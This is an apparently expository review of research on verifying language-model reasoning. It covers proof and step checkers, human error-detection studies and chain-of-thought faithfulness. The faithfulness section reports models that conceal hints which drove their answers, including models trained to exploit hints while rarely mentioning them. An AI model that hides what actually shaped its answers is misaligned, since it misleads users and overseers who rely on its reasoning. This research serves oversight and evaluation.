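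| Model, July 2026 | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its reason was wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. A test that scored only the verdicts would give it full credit for these cases, and a mathematician who followed its explanation could repair the wrong part of the proof.

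The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 was stricter. In a breakdown of its errors, 94 of its 95 rejections of valid proofs came from excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. On a subset of doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more of the invalid proofs, but also more of the valid ones.

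These rates are probably worse than a user would see on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed the easy cases. They had a smaller model check each candidate proof several times and kept only the proofs on which its verdicts varied.

Their experts also read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error. Model-written proofs often contain a minor slip, such as a mistake in notation, before the fatal flaw, so the experts recorded recoverable errors separately from the first fatal one. If a benchmark labels only the first error, a checker that ignores the slip and finds the fatal flaw gets no credit. A checker can therefore score low at finding first errors and still catch the fatal ones.

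### Longer thinking, repeated runs and smaller pieces

More computation can help, depending on how the checker uses it. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, from low to high, its score on individual steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 runs at the low setting made little difference, probably because the runs shared most of their mistakes.

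Kong and colleagues used a stricter rule with a checker they had trained on about 2,000 expert annotations. The checker reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if every run does. On 94 proofs held out from training, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the runs had been independent, all eight would have accepted just 19% of the valid proofs, so the runs agreed closely. The full system scored 82.1 on combined accuracy on these proofs, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5, though this score covers only the verdicts and not the reasons for them.

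Another approach is to rewrite the proof before checking it. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. In one olympiad solution, an early result shows that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this to conclude that all the nonzero members have the same sign, which doesn't follow. The rewriting puts the early result and the lemma next to each other, which makes the error easier to see.

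With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, the modular method and an ordinary reading both found around 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. Grading the original steps one at a time did worse than the full method, so cutting the text into pieces was not enough by itself.

Errors in research papers were much harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics preprints whose authors had later disclosed an error, with 109 known errors in total. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors and flagged several other places in each paper. Some of those places may contain real errors that the authors never mentioned, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

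A smaller test avoids that problem. It uses 16 AI-written proofs of research-level statements, in which mathematicians had identified 24 errors as referees. In a single run, GPT-5.5 with the modular method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections matched a referee's. An ordinary reading found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched. Thirteen of the 16 proofs were flawed, so a smaller share of objections would be right in a collection of mostly sound proofs.

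*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) treats every step as unverified until a model has derived it from stated premises. Its test set is too small to show how much this helps, because an ordinary reading of the whole proof had already caught eight of the ten invalid proofs, which left only two for the stricter method to catch.

### Planted errors

Finding and labelling natural mistakes takes so much expert time that many researchers plant mistakes instead. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o add particular kinds of flaw to correct solutions, producing 6,216 test problems. Volunteers checked a tenth of them and judged over 92% of the alterations correct, so a few percent of the labels may be wrong. People scored 83.8 on the test and the best model scored 68.8. These scores cover more than validity, because some of the flaws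 are redundant steps that don't make the solution invalid.

In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start from a chain of logical deductions that a symbolic prover has verified. They corrupt one step and recompute the later steps so that they follow from the false one. For most error types, the prover also confirms that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. A language model then translates the chain into ordinary prose. Because they introduced the error themselves, they know where the first wrong step is without needing annotators.

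On 100 of these chains, Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of steps correctly and identified the first error in 82.5% of chains. GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5%. Chi and Wang conclude that locating the first error involves more than ordinary step classification. However, much of the gap between the two scores could arise because a checker must judge several steps in a row correctly to find the first error. If its mistakes are independent, a checker that is right about 86.6% of steps has a 56% chance of being right about four in a row.

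Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. A model that edits a finished solution can leave traces, such as a change of style or a later line that still uses the original, correct value. Chi and Wang's recomputation removes these leftover values. The designer also chooses which errors to plant and how often. Natural errors occur when a model tries to solve the problem, and a checker with similar training may accept the same bad step.

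*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) compares models' marks with reference marks on a human set and a synthetic set. The models' marks were closer to the reference on the synthetic set, but the models ranked in the same order on both. Synthetic tests may therefore be better for comparing checkers than for estimating how many errors a checker will miss in practice. Even the strongest models rarely gave exactly the same mark as the human graders, though most leading models came close.

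### When a model corrects itself

Models that reason at length often correct their own mistakes. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) point out that many labelling methods assume every step after the first error is wrong, and so mislabel the steps that follow a successful correction. They distinguish error propagation, where a step builds on an earlier mistake, from error cessation, where the model stops relying on it. They used a language model to apply these labels to 1.7 million training samples, and acknowledge that the labels can only be as accurate as that model.

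*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that accounts for later steps fixing earlier errors. For each step, the model estimates the probability that the step introduces an error into a sound derivation (the break probability, b) and the probability that it fixes a derivation with an unresolved error (the repair probability, r). If v is the probability that the derivation was sound before the step, the probability that it is sound afterwards is v(1 − b) + (1 − v)r.

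If a derivation is certainly sound, its score is 1. If the next step has a break probability of 0.8, the score drops to 0.2. If the following step has a repair probability of 0.9 and no chance of breaking anything, the score recovers to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. Someone deciding whether to use the answer needs this final score, because it estimates whether the current derivation is sound, but someone looking for the mistake needs the earlier drop.

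This design also lets developers train on final answers, because the last score depends on all the earlier break and repair probabilities. Gan and colleagues still use human step labels to tie the intermediate scores to particular steps. These labels come from PRM800K, whose annotators stopped at the first error, so the labels contain no examples of a later step repairing an error. The model has to learn about repairs from the final-answer labels.

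### Science, medicine and law

Checkers that work in mathematics often do worse elsewhere. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 model-written solutions in physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and several kinds of logical reasoning, and had people mark the first error. Process reward models and critics both did markedly worse on these solutions than on mathematics. Process reward models tended to overlook errors, while critics tended to report too many.

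This is probably partly because developers had trained most of these process reward models only on mathematics. The types of error also differed. In biology, 43.5% were mistakes of outside knowledge, while in chemistry 46.5% were miscalculations. A checker can find a miscalculation by redoing the calculation, but careful logic won't reveal a false statement about a protein if the checker doesn't know the fact.

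*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,500 chains of clinical reasoning with planted errors, each paired with its correct original. The 14 types of error include inventing a test result and leaving out a safety check. In one example, the altered chain invents a result for AFP, a blood marker for some tumours, but still reaches the correct diagnosis. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material. Two physicians who independently judged the same steps in a sample of altered chains agreed on 84.7% of the steps, so even the experts' labels are uncertain.

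The best critic, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4 on a measure that balances finding wrong steps against passing correct ones. A much smaller process reward model, trained on similar planted errors, scored 86.6 and identified the first error in 89.0% of the altered chains. Using physicians' corrections in the training data cut its false alarm rate on correct chains from 5.6% to 2.1%. These figures may not hold for mistakes that a medical model makes on its own, because the same process produced the training and test errors. The reward model also missed nearly half of the errors in which a necessary earlier step was absent, and about a third of the missing safety checks.

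The evidence from law is less useful for judging how well models locate errors. *AR-BENCH* (2026) tests whether models can detect, classify and correct errors in court judgments. General-purpose models did better than specialised legal models, even those of similar size. But these tasks don't require a model to name the first faulty step in the court's reasoning.

The checker in *LegalReasoner* (2025) rates each step for correctness, progress towards a judgment and potential, then uses the lowest of the three ratings. A step that states the law correctly but doesn't advance the case can therefore get the same flag as one that misstates the law.

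## Experiments with people who check reasoning steps

Automatic checkers often miss the first error in a model's reasoning, and people often decide whether to use its answer. Researchers have therefore tested whether seeing the model's steps helps people catch its mistakes. Readers can often find the bad step in short problems with planted errors, but they do only slightly better than guessing on hard problems with long reasoning. In some experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

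### Six formats for the same problems

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 university students check reasoning written by GPT-5 in six formats:

- a direct answer with little or no working
- plain step-by-step reasoning
- several chains of reasoning, with a majority vote on the answer
- a plan, followed by its execution
- a series of subproblems, solved in order
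- a general template, filled in for the problem

The problems were school arithmetic, questions that combine facts from several texts, and logic and symbol puzzles. The researchers kept 27 problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format. They made 42 faulty traces by planting one error in each, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Each student worked on three problems, one to test whether they understood the reasoning's structure, one to test whether they could find errors, and one to measure trust. Students saw each of their problems in all six formats, in random order.

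| Format | False alarms on correct traces | Faulty traces flagged | Right step, if the reader named one | Right step, out of all faulty traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% (3/24) | 96% (25/26) | 60.0% (15/25) | 58% |
| Plain steps | 7.7% (2/26) | 92% (22/24) | 95.5% (21/22) | 88% |
| Several chains | 12.5% (13/104) | 93% (43/46) | 73.2% (30/41) | 65% |
| Plan and execution | 19.2% (5/26) | 96% (23/24) | 57.1% (12/21) | 50% |
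| Subproblems | 20.8% (5/24) | 92% (24/26) | 90.5% (19/21) | 73% |
| Template | 17.4% (4/23) | 96% (26/27) | 52.2% (12/23) | 44% |

In the first two columns of results, "I cannot determine" counts as a flag. Lim and colleagues' localisation score leaves out readers who missed the error or couldn't decide, so the last column gives the share of all faulty traces in which the reader named the right step.

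Students flagged more than 90% of faulty traces in every format, including direct answers, so the extra working didn't help them notice that something was wrong. Plain steps did help them locate the error. One likely reason for the high detection rate is that each student saw six versions of the same problem and could compare them. Someone who sees only one solution would probably miss more errors.

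Even students who found the right step chose the correct type of error in only 43 of 109 cases, and in none of the 12 cases where the format was a plan and its execution.

Thirteen students chose the plan as the most helpful format overall, 11 chose plain steps and 11 chose subproblems. Subproblems got the most votes for showing where the reasoning went wrong, although students raised more false alarms on them than on plain steps. A two-vote lead is weak evidence that people prefer plans, but many students liked formats that didn't improve their checking.

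The students also disagreed about which steps mattered. Lim and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the step most important to the answer, alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, with 0.30 for plain steps. For the step that introduced an important supporting fact, alpha for plain steps was 0.07.

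People agree more when they have fewer options. In *GPO* (2025), which presents a method for training models on critical steps, 50 students picked the most critical of four steps in each of five solutions. The method had selected one of the four, and the other three were random. Depending on the solution, 44% to 88% of students chose the method's step, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But random alternatives may be easy to rule out, and a reader of a full trace has to consider every step.

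On five-point scales, students said they would rely most on plain steps (4.04, compared with 3.88 for the plan) and found them easiest to understand. They were most inclined to verify direct answers. However, the researchers planted errors only in the traces for the error-finding task, so the trust ratings don't show whether students trusted sound reasoning more than flawed reasoning.

### Could the differences be chance?

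Lim and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests, but their appendix gives the raw counts. From these counts, the 95% confidence intervals for the false alarm rate are about 2% to 24% for plain steps and 9% to 38% for the plan. If the two formats being compared were equally good, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed would be about 0.42 for plain steps against the plan and 0.24 for plain steps against subproblems (Fisher's exact test), so both gaps could easily be due to chance.

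The gap in localisation between plain steps and the plan is harder to dismiss. The same test gives a probability of about 0.004 for 21 of 22 against 12 of 21, or 0.01 if all the faulty traces count. But the test assumes independent judgements, and many students judged the same few traces. Lim and colleagues planted errors in only six plain traces and six plans. If the error in one or two of the plans was hard to assign to a single step, several readers would have lost credit. The result is therefore good evidence about these traces but weaker evidence about plans in general. Readers who named a step did about equally well with plain steps and subproblems.

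The results may also not extend far beyond this setting. All the students came from courses taught by one of the researchers, one model wrote all the traces, and the traces averaged fewer than four steps. Requiring a correct answer in all six formats probably favoured easy problems.

### Better displays and natural errors

Other work suggests that a more structured display can help people find errors. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 undergraduates school maths solutions of four to seven steps. One group read plain text, while the others used interactive displays that let them move through the steps and follow colour-coded quantities. The plain-text group found the step with the error 66.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for a group that saw the steps as a graph, a statistically significant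 difference.

Nine of every ten solutions in that experiment contained a planted error. A reader who rejected every solution would have scored 90% on the correct-or-incorrect verdict, higher than any group's average. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

Adding structure to the reasoning steps didn't help readers when the errors were a model's own. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) showed 80 online participants two correct and two incorrect solutions by Llama-3.3-70B. Some participants read plain steps, while others read steps that restated the information they used and linked to the earlier steps they relied on.

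Participants judged 68% of the plain solutions and 62% of the self-contained ones correctly, but the difference was not significant. Guessing would give 50%. They still rated the self-contained steps as more useful and easier to use. The self-contained solutions were about three times as long as the plain ones, which may have cancelled out any benefit. Across both groups, 43 of the 80 participants recognised neither of the wrong answers.

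These were grade-school problems, so the participants could probably have solved many of them. Natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, but we can't tell from this comparison because Schröppel's participants also differed from the students in the other two experiments.

### Long traces on hard problems

Reasoning models often write far more than four steps. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a long trace. The users described it as too long and repetitive, and several couldn't connect conclusions to their premises after the model had corrected itself. Some started their search from the plan, and others from key assumptions or repeated passages. This was a small survey to guide the design of a tool, so it shows what people find difficult but not how often they fail.

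In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw different supporting material, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

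| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. Their results for full traces are a little more favourable than this conclusion suggests, because people who saw them accepted more correct answers and no more wrong ones. But the traces didn't help people reject wrong answers, which is the main reason to check. With about 200 judgements per group, the gain in overall accuracy from 53.8% to 60.4% could be chance, as could the lower acceptance of wrong answers by people who saw both sides of the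 argument.

Readers were right less often when they rated a trace as helpful. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time. When they rated the trace as unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and were right 67% of the time.

### When explanations persuade

The worry that explanations encourage blind trust is older than reasoning models. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendations, right or wrong.

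*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found the same with language models. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from prepared AI responses. Supporting details increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, as did contradictions within an explanation, though the finding about contradictions comes from only three explanations.

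If contradictions are useful warnings, flaws that leave the text consistent may be the most dangerous. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 online participants, who each read one AI judgement about a moral situation shown in an image and a short text. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of reasoning chains with a planted contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, and only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They reported errors in 15.5% of sound chains. The confidence interval for missing steps runs from 32.6% to 46.6%, well below the intervals for the other two flaws, so this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

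Automatic checkers have similar trouble with omissions. Confident wording also cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, but it had no clear effect on how much people said they trusted the system.

Persuasive AI support can mislead even experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI answers led them to correct 110 wrong answers, but also to abandon 23 correct ones.

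When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers didn't assign this support at random, so some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others. The physicians also saw citations rather than reasoning steps, so the experiment shows how experts treat evidence, not how well they follow a derivation.

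### Whether checking costs less than solving

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a reason for many of these results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their example is a maze. Finding a way through may take a long search, but if an AI highlights a path, a person can quickly check it by following it. A list of the features that influenced an AI's prediction doesn't let a person check the prediction in this way, even if the list is accurate.

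Fok and Weld reviewed experiments on 29 decision tasks to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, and in three of the other 24. In two of those three, from Bansal and colleagues, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known.

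*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from checking. If reading the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task alone, it shouldn't change how often people accept wrong answers. If the explanation makes checking much easier, they should accept fewer wrong answers.

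Checking steps can't save much time on school maths. Zhou and colleagues' participants took about a minute per solution, and an undergraduate could probably solve many of these problems in a similar time. This may be why Lim and colleagues' students noticed errors just as often in direct answers. But steps can be worth reading even when they don't make an answer quicker to judge, because solving a problem yourself doesn't show where someone else went wrong.

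The exam problems test the argument differently, because Palod and colleagues asked people whether they could solve each one. Among people who said they couldn't, accuracy rose from 46.7% with the answer alone to 58.9% with the full trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it fell from 80.0% to 63.6%. This fits the idea that steps help most when people can't solve the problem themselves. But people sorted themselves into these groups, and 58.9% is still close to guessing. Checking a long trace may take less effort than solving the problem and still be too hard for a non-expert.

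Missing steps are hard to find for a similar reason, since noticing one can take nearly as much work as constructing the argument. Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment caught few of the omissions, which is consistent with this.

The effort of checking can't explain all the results, however. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers more often when they were given explanations. If the explanations had merely failed to make checking easier, that rate should have stayed the same. An easy check can also test the wrong thing. The physicians could quickly judge whether a citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but that didn't establish that the answer was right for the particular case.

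## Whether the written reasoning reflects how the answer was reached

When someone blames a wrong answer on a false step in the chain of thought, they assume the answer came from the written steps. If the model reached its answer some other way, correcting the step might not change the answer, and the real cause might not appear in the text.

Checking whether an argument is valid doesn't require assuming that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. A gap in a proof is a flaw however the model produced the proof, and if every step follows from the problem, the conclusion is right even if the model had computed it before writing any steps. The assumption matters for explaining errors, because "the model answered 28 because it used a false cosine identity" is a claim about cause. Anyone who wants to fix the model or predict its next mistake needs that claim to be true.

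Unfaithful reasoning isn't a reliable sign of a wrong answer. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compared the earlier steps a model relied on with the ones its argument logically needed, and counted reliance on any other step as unfaithful. Models with more unfaithful reliance were consistently less certain of their answers, but the link between unfaithful reliance and correctness was weak or inconsistent.

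### What the tests can show

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* separates three properties of a faithful chain of thought. A chain is sufficient if it contains enough information to determine the answer, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. A chain can be necessary and still leave out something important. Researchers can't establish necessity by reading the chain, so they have to change it and check whether the answer changes.

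Researchers test whether the written reasoning is complete by planting a hint in the prompt. They ask a question with and without the hint, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. If it doesn't, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer. A mention is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the model may still misdescribe how the hint affected the answer. The test covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant.

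To test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, researchers cut the reasoning short or corrupt a step, then let the model continue. If the answer changes, it depended on the text. If it doesn't, the model may not have used the step, or it may have processed the step and corrected the error. The first explanation suggests that the written reasoning is unfaithful, while the second suggests that the model was using it.

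Resampling tests a step without editing the text. Researchers stop the chain just before the step, let the model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They then do the same from just after the step. Suppose that in the cosine problem, 20 of 50 continuations from before the false identity end at 28, compared with 47 of 50 from after it. These invented numbers would mean that the step raised the probability of that answer from 40% to 94%, which is a good reason to attribute the answer to it. If both counts were 47, the model would already have been likely to answer 28 before the step.

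### Hints that go unmentioned

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they put biasing features into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers but didn't appear in the models' explanations.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and another put the answer in fake metadata. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For a group of hints that included answers obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity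 doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a hinted wrong answer. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, where the hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint. A step checker could correctly mark the first false claim about fish as the first error, but the hint would have caused the answer.

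Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found much more variation. When a hint influenced their answers, the models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. So the low rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 don't apply to reasoning models in general.

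How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The rate at which models acknowledge hints is also hard to measure, because it depends on what counts as acknowledgment. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 answers in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that tested whether a model would go along with a suggested answer, agreement between classifiers was sometimes barely better than chance. Small differences between models in separate studies are therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

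A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final responses. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress any mention of it in the response. A simpler explanation is that a short response leaves out most of the thinking. Either way, a user who sees only the response would usually not learn about the hint.

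### Corrupted steps

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues took chains of thought written by Claude models and cut them short, paraphrased them or added mistakes. According to Young, they found that how much the chain influenced the answer varied substantially from task to task. A model can therefore depend on its written steps for some kinds of problems but not others.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models altered openings of solutions to grade-school maths problems and had the models finish them. They tested each kind of alteration on 100 problems and compared the results with those for the unaltered openings.

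| Change to the opening steps | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy, altered | Largest drop for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 96.4% | 78.4% | 58 points |
| Different units | 94.8% | 86.2% | 33 points |
| False claim about what the problem's author thinks | 96.4% | 93.5% | 17 points |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% | 15 points |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 97.8% | 97.4% | 6 points |

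Wrong calculations did by far the most damage, mainly to small models. In one problem, the altered solution gave the sum of 42 and 14 buttons as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27, when the right answer was 28. Here the written step clearly determined the answer.

Larger models often repaired the error. One altered solution contained the line 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash labeled this a typo and used 33. Mistral Large also used 33, but its output began with a proposal to correct any mistakes and never identified the wrong number. The false line was the first error in both solutions but did not affect either answer.

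Some of the answers counted as wrong in the table after a change of units may have been correct in another unit, because many questions didn't specify one. With 100 problems, a drop of a point or two could be chance. The opening steps came from the dataset's solutions, so the experiment shows how models treat reasoning they are given, which may differ from how they treat their own.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the models' own chains instead. They took problems that all nine of their open-weight models had solved, including 600 competition maths problems, and intervened at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through each chain. The seven interventions included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a passage from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything written so far. Each model then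 continued its own altered chain eight times.

The models usually still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Early interventions did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, separated by some of their own reasoning.

The models' next sentences suggest that they were responding to what was written, although this result alone could mean that they ignored it. In one chain, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, and the model rejected it and went back to the equation in the problem. Normally about 15% of sentences in a chain expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. That share rose sharply after most interventions and returned to normal within about five sentences.

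Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It kept the content but removed much of the doubt, and the share of sentences expressing doubt in the model's continuation fell to about 8%. It also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other intervention, including the false statements, and shortened the rest of the chain in seven of the nine models. But the paraphrase rewrote the whole chain up to that point, while the other interventions changed only the latest step, so the amount of altered text may explain some of the difference.

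Adding the word "Wait" after an intervention gives more direct evidence that such phrases affect the outcome. On logic problems, it raised the recovery rate by about 20 points when the researchers inserted the start of an unrelated chain of reasoning early on. For most other interventions, it added a few points at most. A step checker would find nothing to verify in "Wait", even though the word can determine whether the model recovers.

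Planted errors may again be easier to catch than natural ones, and the researchers tested only problems that the models could already solve.

### Which steps change the answer

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to measure how much each step changes the distribution of a model's answers. This measure doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards its eventual answer or away from it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) also measured the direction of the change, then tested whether a reader could identify the important steps from the text.

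One study measures a step's importance by its advantage. In most of its analysis, this is the change the step makes to the probability of the answer the model actually gave, right or wrong. That makes the measure better suited to finding what caused the answer than completion-based labels, which count only correct answers.

The text can mislead about which steps matter, as it does in one attempt at a geometry problem. One step raises the possibility of an error in setting up the problem, and another raises the possibility of an error in the coordinates of point A. Although the two look equally important, the first didn't change the probability of the final answer, while the second led the model to a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

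#### Separating real changes from noise

Du and colleagues estimated each probability from 50 continuations, too few to detect small changes between neighbouring steps. In the worst case, a single comparison can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 continuations before and after each step.

They got around this by finding stretches of the chain where the probability stays roughly constant and combining the continuations within each stretch. They call a step consequential if it marks a jump between two stretches, the jump is at least 95% likely to exceed 10 percentage points, and it can be located at that single step from the data. When they repeated the analysis on the other half of the continuations, 97% to 99% of these steps passed again. When they compared each step only with its neighbour, 10% to 36% of the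 results held up.

If the probability climbs gradually over five or ten steps, no single step is responsible, but in simulations this method usually labelled one anyway. The researchers estimate that such climbs occur in a small minority of chains, though more often in long ones.

#### How wrong answers arise

The main data came from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each of which wrote 1,800 solutions to school and competition maths problems. Du and colleagues also tested the smallest model in thinking mode, which produces much longer chains of reasoning. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of the steps in the smallest model's ordinary solutions.

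In correct solutions by the ordinary models, steps that expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work were the most likely to be consequential. In wrong solutions, the most likely was the step that stated the final answer. Du and colleagues suggest that these models often produce a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it. When that happens, the earlier steps don't contain the cause of the error.

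In 48% to 56% of the ordinary models' wrong answers, a single step accounted for at least half the rise in the answer's probability. In thinking mode, this was true of only 24%, and a gradual rise was much more common, at 59%. Many wrong answers from the thinking model may therefore have no single step as their cause, even if the text contains a clear first error.

Thinking mode also increased the share of solutions that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, to 61% from 24%. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. Their measurements don't quite establish this, because each continuation from the first step still includes a full chain of new reasoning. The model may need that reasoning but be able to reach the correct answer by many different routes.

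The same caution applies to any step with no advantage. Low advantage means that the step was predictable, but the model may still have needed it. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. If the model would always compute a certain part correctly, writing that part down doesn't change the probability of the answer, even though the answer may depend on it.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026) claims that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Resampling alone can't confirm this, which is one reason researchers also measure the network's internal activity.

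#### Finding the important steps by reading

The readers in this experiment were language models, not people. Du and colleagues gave four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, a complete solution and asked them to rate how important each step was. They also trained versions of these models, which they call critics, on the measured probabilities.

They scored each reader on how well it ranked consequential steps above the rest, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking would normally score 1, and a random one about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential. Because the measurements are noisy, even a reader who knew the true advantages would score about 0.6. The best untrained reader scored 0.065 on problems from the main collections and 0.080 on a separate competition set.

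Training helped a great deal, but mostly on solutions with wrong answers:

| Final answer | Random ranking | Trained critics | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | about 0.02 | 0.28 to 0.30 | about 0.6 |
| Right | about 0.02 | 0.065 to 0.10 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

For wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps that the better critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the ceiling for that test. This is encouraging for diagnosing failures, but the critics may have benefited from an easy clue. The consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the answer, and a reader can recognise that step without understanding the mistake.

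For right answers, only 8% to 16% of the top-ranked steps were consequential. The larger critics did no better than the smallest, which suggests that the text may not contain much of the information needed to identify consequential steps. That would make sense, because advantage depends on what else the model might have written, so the same sentence could be a breakthrough for a weak model and routine for a strong one.

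People might do better than these readers, but the students in Lim and colleagues' study often disagreed about which step mattered most, so many of them must have been wrong.

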